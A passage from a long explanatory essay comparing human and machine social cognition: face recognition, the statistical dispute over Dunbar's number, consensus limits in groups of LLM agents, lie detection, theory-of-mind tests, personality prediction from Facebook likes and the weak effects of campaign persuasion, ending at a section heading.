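The gain comes from judges making different mistakes. If two judges make independent errors, the best combination of their evidence has a d′ of

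√(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Two judges who each have a d′ of 2 would be right 84 per cent of the time when choosing between two faces. If their errors were independent, together they would have a d′ of 2.83 and be right 92 per cent of the time. Two people who have learnt to look at faces in the same way will share many errors, so combining their judgements helps less. A machine's errors are more likely to differ from a person's. As of 2018, then, an examiner could still get information from a pair of faces that the best algorithm missed, and neither had reached the limit alone.

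The gain may shrink as machines improve. Abbasi's group found that the best human recognisers agreed with the AI systems at least 15 per cent more often than other people did. Some of that agreement must come from both being right, but if they also share errors, the person adds less. If one judge is much weaker than the other, a simple average of their judgments can do worse than the stronger judge alone.

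Police often combine people and software differently, with the software returning a list of candidates for a human to review. In his slides on face searching, NIST's Patrick Grother calls these systems "investigative", as opposed to "lights out" systems, which decide on a match by themselves. The reviewer's job is hard because the candidates are all strangers, and the software has picked the closest lookalikes from a huge gallery. Nautilus describes how police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for a theft in Louisiana after a search based on blurry shop video. A mole on his face should have ruled him out, but he spent a week in jail before the police realised their mistake.

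### In what sense human face recognition is optimal

Human face recognition is far from optimal by the strictest standard, which is the best performance that the available information allows. Participants in Gold's experiment used about 1 per cent of that information, and people often make errors with clear photographs of strangers. The conclusion of the argument from evolution is therefore wrong for unfamiliar faces.

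Even when judged only against what a brain can do, the average person falls short at face recognition, because super-recognisers do far better at the whole task with the same kind of brain. But most people do look at very nearly the best place on a face, given that the eye has a fovea, and this is probably the clearest case of near-optimal behaviour in face recognition.

Human face recognition may well be near-optimal for reproduction, though nobody has measured this directly. People almost never fail to recognise the few hundred people who matter in their lives, so natural selection may have had little left to improve, even if people are bad at matching strangers to their passport photos. People also make so few mistakes with their own friends and family that a machine could do little better at recognising them.

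## Dunbar's number and keeping track of relationships

A person knows about 5,000 faces but has a personal relationship with far fewer people. Each side of a relationship has to remember what the other has done, whom they like and whom they have fallen out with, and keep that knowledge up to date. Dunbar's number is the estimate that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. If the limit is real and brain size causes it, a machine with a larger memory might easily exceed it, even though humans were supposedly under strong selection for social skill for a long time.

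### Deriving the number

The number comes from the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who began by asking why primates have such large brains. *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998) argued that the brain uses so much energy that a large one must provide a benefit that outweighs this use, even when a large body or a rich diet makes growth possible. A large brain might help primates find scattered fruit, remember a large territory, extract hidden food or manage a complicated social life.

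In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar compared the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, across primate species. It correlated with group size, which he used as a rough measure of social complexity, but not with any of his measures of foraging. He also cited work by Barton and Purvis, who found that the relative size of the hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, correlated with the area over which a species ranges but not with group size. Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can follow at once.

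A year later Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, applied the equation from the 1992 study to people. For 36 genera of primates (a genus is a set of closely related species), the best-fitting line was

log₁₀(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(C)

Here N is the average group size and C is the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. A human brain of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres has a neocortex of 1,006.5, which leaves 245.3 for the rest, so C is about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying that by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, and ten to the power of 2.170 is about 148. Dunbar gave 147.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 100.2 to 231.1.

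On Dunbar's line, doubling the neocortex ratio multiplies the predicted group size by more than ten, and a 10 per cent error in the ratio changes the prediction by almost 40 per cent. The human ratio is about 50 per cent larger than that of any other primate, so the prediction extends the line well beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged this and called his aim exploratory. Other measures of brain size gave predictions of between 107.6 and 248.6.

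### Groups of 150 and the layers around them

Dunbar later recalled in The Conversation that the figure seemed low, so he went to the library to look for data on human groups. He found that hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers had groups of three typical sizes. Overnight camps averaged 38 people and tribes averaged 1,155. Villages or clans fell in between, averaging 148 in the nine societies with accurate counts and ranging from 90 to 222. Some clans lived scattered for most of the year and met only for rituals, but their members knew one another personally.

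In *Mind the Gap; or Why Humans Are Not Just Great Apes*, Dunbar (2008) placed these groups in nested circles of about 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 people, each about three times the size of the one inside it. People feel closest to those in the inner circles and see them most often. The circle of 150 contains everyone with whom a person has a relationship of trust and obligation. The person may know the names and faces of people outside it, but relies more on general rules to deal with them, often helped by a uniform or a badge of rank.

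Dunbar's evidence for the circle of 150 includes 43 British Christmas-card lists, which reached an average of 154 people, and 213 hunter-gatherer clans, which averaged 165 people. The Hutterites, a religious group who farm communally in North America, split their settlements at about 150. A company in most modern armies has 100 to 200 soldiers. Dunbar later reported the same layers in telephone records and on Facebook and Twitter.

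The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Dunbar had not said in advance which kind of group should match. If human groups come in layers, each three times the size of the one below, a predicted range whose upper bound is 2.3 times its lower bound would contain one of the layers about three-quarters of the time, even if the range were placed at random. The average of 148 is much closer to the predicted value than falling within the range requires, but it comes from only nine societies.

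The examples also measure different things. In a hunter-gatherer community, everyone knows roughly the same 150 people. A soldier in a company of 150 also has family and friends elsewhere, so the company's size doesn't measure the soldier's social circle. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, joke that when the Swedish tax authority reorganised its offices to stay within 150 people, it must have assumed that its employees had no family or friends outside work.

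### The dispute over the statistics

Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the derivation with larger sets of data and with methods that allow for shared ancestry. Chimpanzees and gorillas resemble each other partly because they inherited traits from the same ancestor, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. One of the methods was Bayesian, and the other was a form of least-squares regression, which fits a line to the data. Both produced estimates of average human group size, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

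| Predictor of group size | Bayesian | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex and rest of brain (71 species) | 69.2 (3.8–292.0) | 16.4 (2.1–127.7) |
| Neocortex ratio (71 species) | 108.6 (4.6–520.0) | 42.0 (5.2–336.3) |
| Brain and body weight (142 species) | 79.8 (4.1–329.9) | 23.6 (3.2–175.6) |
| Brain volume and body weight (126 species) | 79.1 (4.0–335.4) | 23.8 (3.2–177.8) |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider the analysis that produced 69.2 the best test of Dunbar's original idea, but its interval runs from 4 to 292 people. They also point out that the equation predicts an average, whereas people quote Dunbar's number as a maximum. In 1993, Dunbar defended using averages because a primate group at its largest is about to split, so the average better represents the size the animals can sustain. That may be true of monkeys, but it doesn't make an average across species a limit for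 individual people.

In *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, Dunbar replied that errors in the brain measurements make the line from ordinary regression too flat, so it predicts too small a group size for humans, who lie beyond its right-hand end. On his own data, ordinary regression predicted 82.4, and his preferred method, reduced major axis regression, predicted 132.0. He also argued that primates fall into four "grades", each with its own line, and that humans belong with the apes. The line for that grade predicted 152.2, with an interval from 100.0 to 227.5. The average across 24 samples of real human groups was 154.

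This last result is weaker than it looks because, by Dunbar's description, the grade includes humans as well as apes, so the human group size helped determine the line that then "predicted" it. His equation for apes alone gives about 140 at a ratio of 4.1. That is still close to 150, but the line is based on only four genera: gibbons, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees.

Lind and Lindenfors objected in The Conversation that every new choice of species or method produces a new Dunbar's number, and that the grades don't account for how species are related. The grades predate this dispute, since Kudo and Dunbar reported as many as four in *Neocortex size and social network size in primates* in 2001. But Dunbar assigned species to grades with a clustering algorithm, and separate lines fitted to clusters will naturally fit better than one line through all the species. Lind and Lindenfors also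 calculated Dunbar's numbers of 289.8 and, using only monkeys and apes, 404.1. They offered these figures to illustrate how badly the approach works.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which interval to use. A narrow interval shows the uncertainty about the regression line itself, while a wide one shows where a single new species is likely to fall. For ordinary regression on his data, Dunbar gives a narrow interval of 56.2 to 121.6 and a wide one of 25.7 to 245.5. (He calls the narrow one a "prediction interval", a name statisticians normally give to the wide one.) He prefers the narrow interval because he wants to predict the average for humans, not the spread of individual groups. But every point on the graph is already the average for a genus, and these averages scatter around the line. Humans are one more such point, so the wide interval is the right one. On that reading, the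 data on primate brains only narrow the predicted size of human groups to between a few dozen and a few hundred, and any more precise claim has to rest on evidence from people.

### Diet and time

Group life may also not have been the main reason primate brains grew. In 2017 DeCasien and colleagues, and separately Powell and colleagues, concluded that diet predicts brain size in primates and that group size does not. Dunbar objects that they treated diet and group size as competing explanations when both were part of the same process. In his account, animals that needed larger groups evolved larger brains to manage them, and could feed those brains only by eating better. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, adds that brains grew in species that relied on large groups for protection against predators, and grew significantly only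 in those that ate more fruit.

Large brains can evolve for reasons other than social life, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reports for the group that includes octopuses and squid. In primates, too, the brain may have grown as a general-purpose processor that helped with finding food and learning skills, and also happened to handle relationships. Selection for tracking relationships would then have been weaker than the argument from evolution assumes. As Dunbar points out, brain size could still limit the number of relationships, because an ability can have a limit whatever it evolved for.

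Time may set a tighter limit than memory. Monkeys and apes maintain their bonds by grooming one another, and Dunbar found that the percentage of the day that a species spends on grooming, G, rises with the size of its groups:

G = −0.772 + 0.287 × N

By the equation relating grooming time to group size, a group of 148 would need to groom for 42 per cent of the day. Primates seem unable to spare more than about 20 per cent, which would support a group of about 72. Dunbar proposed that language evolved as a less time-consuming way to bond, since people can talk while they work and to several others at once. For group size to rise from the chimpanzee average of 53.5 to 147.8, a speaker would have to reach an average of 2.8 listeners. Dunbar and a colleague counted about 2.4 listeners per speaker in a university refectory. However, voices fade with distance, and no more than about five people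 can stand in a circle and talk comfortably, so the small size of conversations may have more to do with acoustics than with bonding.

Keeping up relationships also takes time. Someone who has two hours a day for social life has 840 minutes a week. If they give an hour to each of the five closest people in a network of 150, they have less than four minutes for each of the other 145. Limited time alone could therefore produce a few close relationships and many weak ones, even in a person with a perfect memory. Dunbar now explains the layers in human social networks as a trade-off between the time relationships take and the benefits they bring. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists time, memory, motivation and cognitive ability as joint constraints.

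Some evidence suggests that the brain matters as well. In *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, Dunbar reports that people and monkeys with larger social networks tend to have larger brain areas for managing relationships. This is only a correlation, and a busy social life might enlarge those areas.

### A limit on capacity is not a bad algorithm

If people really can maintain only about 150 relationships, their capacity is limited, but we could infer little from that about how good their cognitive algorithm is. The algorithm might still make the best possible use of that capacity.

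The task also gets harder much faster than the group grows. To predict whether Anna will take your side against Ben, you need to know how Anna and Ben get on, so you have to follow other people's relationships as well as your own. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, 50 form 1,225 and 150 form 11,175. A group of 1,500 has more than 1.1 million, about a hundred times as many as a group of 150.

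People can group others into families and factions instead of remembering 11,175 separate facts about who likes whom. If two families of 15 are feuding, remembering that one fact covers 225 pairs of people. Gossip also saves effort by letting people learn about events they did not witness. In the refectory conversations that Dunbar analysed, about 38 per cent of the content concerned personal relationships and another 24 per cent personal experiences. Both habits look like sensible ways to use a limited brain, though that doesn't show that people use them as well as possible.

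A limit on relationships might even be optimal. Suppose the nth relationship brings a benefit of b/n, because each new friend adds less than the last, and every relationship takes effort c to maintain. Adding relationships is worthwhile until b/n falls to c, at n = b/c. If b is 150 and c is 1, the best number is 150, and each further relationship takes more effort than it is worth. If the effort halves, the best number doubles to 300, with no change in how anyone thinks. A machine whose memory takes fewer resources might therefore maintain more relationships than a person simply because each one takes less effort.

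To find out how good the human algorithm is, researchers would have to test how well people predict who will side with whom, compared with an ideal observer that has seen the same encounters. Counts of friends and Christmas cards don't measure this. Whether people are near-optimal is therefore much less settled here than for faces, where researchers have made the measurements and people fall far short.

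### How institutions get round the limit

Human societies passed 150 members long ago, and Dunbar describes how groups change above that size. The Hutterites say that peer pressure no longer keeps people in line in a larger settlement, and they would rather split than create a police force. The anthropologist Anthony Forge found a similar threshold in New Guinea, above which kinship could no longer hold a community together and people needed formal roles. Raoul Naroll compared 30 societies and found that they needed officials with authority to hold them together once their largest settlement passed 500 people.

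Hierarchy works because it reduces the number of relationships each person has to maintain. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, but a hierarchy in which everyone except the leader has one superior contains only 999,999 links. If everyone above the bottom has ten direct subordinates, six levels below the leader are enough for more than a million people, and nobody needs to know more than eleven others for the chain of command to work. An army can keep growing by combining companies this way, while the soldiers within each company still know one another.

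Writing and law reduce the load further. A ledger records who owes what to whom, so nobody has to remember it, and the record outlives the people who made it. Laws let strangers trade without knowing each other's characters, because each can predict what a court would do if the other cheated. Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon make a related criticism of the whole theory in *Dunbar's Number*. They argue that culture and kinship systems shape how people handle social information, so human groups do not simply follow from the physiology of the brain.

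An AI that keeps track of a million people competes with organisations such as tax offices and banks, as well as with individuals. These organisations already have records on millions of people, but the records contain little about each person. For example, a bank's file may include a missed payment but not the shame the person felt about it.

### What a machine could change

Storage would hardly constrain a machine. A table with one byte for every pair among a million people would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Filling in the table accurately is much harder, since the machine would have to learn how people get on and infer how they feel about one another.

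Holding many conversations at once would be a larger change. If one system talked with a million people for ten minutes a day each, matching it would take more than 10,000 people talking for all of their waking hours. If its builders allowed it, the system could also remember every conversation exactly and use what it learned from each one in all the others. No human has been able to know so many people individually. This is mostly a gain in scale, and the system might have it even if it understood each person no better than a good friend would.

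But a relationship with a machine still takes up the person's time, and they have only so many hours in a day. A machine's attention may also be a weaker sign of commitment. A friend who spends an evening helping you move house shows commitment because they could have spent it elsewhere, whereas a system that can attend to everyone at once gives up very little by attending to you. And the people in Dunbar's circle of 150 are those who would help if asked and would expect help in return, which a good memory alone can't provide.

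### Groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to ask whether groups of AI agents also have a size limit. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether a whole group of agents would come to agree. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, with equal numbers on each side. They then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

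The researchers write m for the lead of the first opinion as a share of the group, so a split of 30 to 20 gives m = 0.2. For almost all of the large language models they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. With a 30–20 split, an agent with a β of 2 joins the majority 69 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 4 does so 83 per cent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a group soon reaches full agreement only if β is larger than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. For 1,000 agents that is about 3.5.

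In most models β fell as the group grew, which produced a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number and conclude that the best models exceed the scale of informal human groups. The comparison is loose because the agents had no memory or past dealings. They had to follow a majority on a list, which is much easier than maintaining 1,000 friendships.

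Results from newer models suggest that the limit was temporary. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found no critical size for Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, which followed even a slight majority at every group size he tested. He also reports no limit for a DeepSeek model whose β stayed at about 1.9, but he tested only whether a lasting majority would form. De Marzo's stricter test requires full agreement, which a β of 1.9 would allow only in groups of up to about 45 agents. Larger groups would settle with about 97 per cent of agents on one side.

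Itkin attributes the limit in older models to trouble reading a long list. When he gave GPT-4o the totals for each side, β no longer declined and the limit disappeared. But GPT-4o also showed no decline when he gave it the list and asked only which opinion was more common. It could apparently read the list, but did not use it reliably when choosing an opinion. Election results give people similar totals, which they could never collect by asking everyone else how they voted.

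Letting agents talk doesn't always help as much. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that most of the open models it tested formed smaller groups in agreement when they could communicate with their neighbours than when they couldn't. They often did no better than agents that moved at random. The models included Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both well behind the current leaders.

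A group can also agree on something false. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a study in which a minority of agents could influence which name a whole population settled on for an object. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, and the population confidently adopted false claims for four of the eight models tested.

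## Reading other people's minds and detecting lies

Keeping track of relationships depends on working out what other people believe, want and intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Someone who knows that Anna dislikes Ben still has to judge whether Anna will admit it, and whether her smile is sincere. People often hide their thoughts, so this task differs from recognising faces, which they seldom disguise.

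### The arms race between liars and listeners

Liars and lie detectors put pressure on each other to improve. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in social thinking more generally. An individual gains by predicting other people and by being hard to predict, so each improvement raises the standard for everyone else. The chapter *Deceit and Self-Deception* adds that liars who get caught often suffer a sharp reversal of fortune, which strengthens selection for lying well.

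This contest is probably the best argument for near-optimal social skill, because it would have led selection to keep refining both sides after people were good enough to get by. By contrast, selection may have stopped improving face recognition once people could reliably recognise members of their own band.

But an arms race can produce extreme abilities that are still far from any limit. Cheetahs and gazelles drove each other to become very fast, yet an ordinary car can outrun both. A listener's success also depends on how well people lie. If liars and listeners improve equally, listeners catch the same share of lies as before, and a skill that worked against one generation of liars may fail against the next.

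Success rates are a poor measure of how well people detect lies, as a children's game shows. One player hides a stone in either hand and the other guesses which. If the hider favours the left hand even slightly, a good guesser will exploit it, so the hider does best by choosing at random. The guesser is then right half the time, however clever. Two perfect players therefore get the same score as two players who aren't thinking. Similarly, if liars were perfect, even the best possible listener would do no better than chance.

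Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that such contests can also stall. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players tend to end up with a few strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and neither side encounters anything new to learn from. Human groups also have alliances and reputations, which may keep the contest going, but a group can settle into habits that no single member gains by changing.

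### How often people catch lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. In a typical study, each judge assessed 16 messages from 16 strangers. The messages lasted about 52 seconds, and usually half were lies. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

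Results varied little between studies. The best group of judges averaged 73 per cent accuracy, but much of the variation came from small samples. Police officers and other professionals did no better than students. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked at individuals and found that the best scores, about 75 per cent, were no higher than lucky guessing would produce.

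Super-recognisers show that a human brain can be much better than average at recognising faces. If nobody is that exceptional at spotting lies, the likely reason is that the messages contain few signs of lying. The judges were also mostly students with no special reason to try hard, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. The 54 per cent figure therefore describes brief encounters with strangers, which were probably a small part of ancestral social life.

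### A weak signal or a weak algorithm?

People might fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. The first explanation long seemed plausible. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, and in fact liars don't do so reliably. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations by separating a judge's accuracy into three parts:

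accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict the judgement) × (how well the two predictions match)

Each part is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Pooling many studies gave

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first number on the right is the smallest, so weak cues are the main limit. In other kinds of judgement that researchers have analysed this way, cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. The last number, 0.93, suggests that people already rely on roughly the right signs. They distrust stories that are implausible or short on detail, as liars' stories tend to be, though they may say that they look for shifty eyes. This could explain why training in the correct signs helps so little. In one experiment, bogus training also improved performance slightly.

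The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly and had to calculate it from the other three. If the errors in the two predictions are related, as they are in other kinds of judgement, it would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86. The 0.21 may also be too high, since the usual conversion would make people right about 58 per cent of the time, rather than 54 per cent. Bond and DePaulo measured accuracy relative to the spread among judges, a different scale from the one used for the cues, so people may use the cues less well than the equation implies.

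Combining the cues as well as possible, with a correlation of 0.36, would give roughly 65 per cent correct, or a d′ of 0.77 (the measure used above for faces). People are right 54 per cent of the time, a d′ of about 0.2, so the efficiency formula gives (0.2/0.77)², or about 7 per cent. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different sets of lies, and careful coders had more time to find the cues than a listener does. Still, it suggests that both explanations are partly right, because the weak signal would keep anyone who relied on these cues below about two-thirds correct, and people fall well short of that limit.

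Better methods can improve lie detection. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) puts human accuracy at around 70 per cent when people use evidence-based tools. Some of these tools make the signs of lying clearer, for example by making the interview mentally harder for a liar or by holding back evidence until the suspect has given an account. Another tells the judge to ignore everything except how detailed the statement is. If such a simple rule beats intuition, people's usual way of judging lies is not the best that a human brain can do. Similarly, people do worse at finding the longest tour than they would by following an easy rule.

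### Self-deception

Lies may leave few signs because liars partly believe them. von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes it easier to deceive others. Someone who believes a flattering story shows no signs of conscious deceit. They also avoid the mental effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart, and others may punish them less if the story turns out to be false.

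The theory fits the arms race well, but it works only if listeners were good enough at catching liars to make self-deception worthwhile. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that the evidence contradicts von Hippel and Trivers's claim that people are good lie detectors. He adds that someone who believes their own story is arguably not lying. Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, finds the idea plausible but thinks many psychological findings count against it. He suggests that people might deceive others better by not caring about the truth.

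Self-deception can't explain most of the experimental results, whatever it may explain outside the laboratory. When an experimenter tells a student to lie, the student knows the statement is false, and judges still do little better than chance.

### Trust as a sensible default

Believing people by default may be a good policy. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally assume others are honest, and lie mainly when the truth gets in the way of their goals. If most statements are true, believing them is usually right. Experiments usually use equal numbers of lies and truths, which hides this advantage. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines this problem in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data.

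Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 statements are lies. A listener with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would catch about 24 of them but wrongly doubt about 370 true statements, and so would be right 603 times. A listener who believed everything would be right 950 times. Even a much more skilled listener, who could reach 74 per cent correct on an equal mix of lies and truths and who adjusted their suspicion as well as possible, should doubt only about five of the 1,000 statements. They would be right about three of those five and would be right 951 times in total, one more than the listener who believed everything.

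This treats all mistakes as equally bad. A listener who could lose everything through one lie should be much more suspicious, and selection for catching such lies could still be strong. Trust explains why people lean toward believing what they hear, but it doesn't explain their low d′, which already corrects for that bias. The better explanation is that detecting lies more accurately would rarely have changed what a sensible listener did.

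Our ancestors also had other ways to catch a liar. Someone who heard a false story about a waterhole could walk there and look, or ask another person. Checking facts and remembering who has lied before may be more useful than watching for signs of nervousness, and these experiments don't test those skills.

Lack of feedback makes it harder to improve at detecting lies. A police officer often never finds out whether a suspect was lying, and listeners by definition don't notice successful lies. Sotala writes that experts need prompt, clear feedback to become skilled, and cites a list of professions that puts livestock judges among the good performers and polygraph judges among the bad ones.

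### Lie detection by machine

If people are missing useful signs, machines might find them. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies from written or transcribed words. They combined results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent on an equal mix of truths and lies. They also collected figures for other methods:

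| Method | Per cent correct |
|---|---|
| People without help (Bond and DePaulo) | 54 |
| Word-counting software, single cues | 55 |
| Standard interviews | 56 |
| Interviews that increase mental effort | 71 |
| Manual scoring of a statement's content | 70 |
| Machine learning on text | 74 |

These methods were tested on different lies, so small differences in the table mean little. But machine learning does clearly better than unaided people, and only slightly better than people using a good procedure. Loconte and colleagues think the agreement between such different methods points to a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent accuracy for detecting lies from words.

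The average may overstate how well machines detect lies. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A program could do well on these by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lies. When researchers tested models on a different dataset from the one used for training, predicted accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points, and some models that could spot false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests language models on three datasets, attributes this kind of failure to differences in how people lie, both between individuals and between cultures.

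Finding out who really lied is also difficult. Only about one report in eight used lies that someone could check. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI did slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but reached nearly 80 per cent on real court trials. But researchers usually infer who lied from the outcome of the case, so a model might be learning which witnesses courts believe.

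In Loconte's data, large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) scored 1.2 points below simple statistical models, while smaller language models specially trained on the task scored 3.5 points above the statistical models. These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, because only 12 reports in the analysis used large language models, most of those just asked the model for a verdict, and the search for studies ended in March 2025. An average over many older models also doesn't show the highest accuracy possible, though the methods' similar scores do suggest that words alone contain limited information about lying.

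Combining people with machines is less promising for detecting lies than it was for faces. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which involving people in the decision tended to worsen an accurate model's performance, and others in which people relied too much on the model's advice.

### She thinks that he thinks

To lie successfully, a person needs some idea of what the listener already believes. Psychologists test children's understanding of other people's beliefs with tasks such as the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say correctly where Sally will look, a child must distinguish Sally's false belief from the marble's actual location.

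Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Anna thinks that Ben wants Carla to believe that Dan is angry" has four levels. Dunbar, who proposed the limit on relationships, puts the usual maximum for adults at about five. But *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading* (O'Grady et al., 2015) found that people could follow at least seven, and that this seemed easier when they watched a scene than when they read a description. So part of the apparent limit may come from the difficulty of untangling long sentences.

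In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did better than adults on such puzzles when they had six levels. This probably gives a machine little advantage in ordinary life, where few situations depend on the sixth level and more depend on getting the first right, such as judging whether Anna is actually angry.

The results on simpler stories are more disputed. The Sally-Anne test appears in many books and papers, so a model might have memorised the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski tried to avoid this by using 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-old children.

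But a new test story can still follow an old pattern. Ullman changed a familiar test in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Even when he made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, the model predicted that a character would expect chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that a system trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, which may excuse this error. GPT-4 also failed some reworded versions of tests that it passed in their original form.

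Researchers have since designed tests that models are very unlikely to have memorised from their training data. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) introduces StorySim, a program that generates stories from a plan of who is where and what they see, with random events in between. Most models did better on questions about where things were than on questions about what the characters believed, and some seemed to rely on shortcuts such as favouring recent events.

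Older tests are now hard to trust. *XToM* (2025), which tests theory of mind in several languages, warns that developers have probably trained their models on most existing benchmarks. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) judged theory of mind to be underdeveloped in the models it tested, but could not check whether they had seen its questions before. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) repeated a call for better-protected tests. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its mistakes are also weak evidence about what current models can do.

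Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. Some researchers think that a system has a theory of mind if it reliably predicts what people believe and do. Others also require it to make those predictions by representing people's beliefs, rather than by relying on patterns in how stories usually go. A failure on a slightly changed story matters on either view, because a system that makes such mistakes will also mispredict real people. If the failures disappeared, the remaining disagreement would matter little to whether machines can read people better than humans do.

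Simple false-belief stories can't settle whether AI could read minds better than people do. Most adults get these stories right, so a machine could at best match them. The stories also state everything that matters in words, whereas a person reading a friend's mood has to pick out the relevant signs from a face, a tone of voice and years of shared history.

### Judging personality from Facebook likes

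Personality allows a more direct comparison, because people and machines can both try to predict how someone will answer a questionnaire. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, used data from 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-question personality test. A computer model predicted users' scores from the pages they had "liked", and some users' friends filled in a short questionnaire about them.

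The model's judgements correlated at 0.56 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. The model needed only 10 likes to do better than a typical work colleague, about 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. Spouses' judgements averaged 0.58, so the model beat them only when it had more likes than most users had given.

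The model had some advantages over the friends. It learned from thousands of people's answers to the same test, while friends had to turn their impressions into ratings on a scale they may never have seen. People's self-descriptions are also an imperfect standard, since a friend may notice vanity that the person does not. However, the friends had met the person, while the model had only a list of likes.

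Neither the model nor the human judges came close to perfect agreement with people's own answers. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in those answers, and a correlation of 0.49 accounts for 24 per cent. Some of the rest is noise that nobody could predict, but the model beat friends using so little information that human judges can hardly have been near the limit of what is predictable. The model can also judge every user who has enough likes, while a spouse needs years to get to know one person.

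## Persuasion

Persuading someone means changing what they believe or do by communicating with them. A persuader needs some theory of mind to choose arguments that suit the listener, but success also depends on how willing the listener is to change. Even a perfect persuader might achieve little with people who are good at resisting. How close the best human persuaders are to the limit therefore depends on how much any persuader could change what a listener believes or does.

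### How little campaigns achieve

Political campaigns employ professional persuaders and have strong incentives to succeed. Researchers measure their effect with field experiments in which a campaign contacts one random group of voters and leaves a similar group alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 such experiments from American general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. The average effect was also zero in the paper's nine new experiments, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact.

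According to a summary by PoliSciData, campaign contact persuaded voters in only two circumstances. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, the campaign contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but such early effects tended to fade. In a briefing for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America used early experiments to find out which voters would listen. In one state, this targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

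An average effect of zero doesn't show that campaigners lack skill. By the end of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard both sides, so a canvasser can tell them little that is new.

### Why listeners resist

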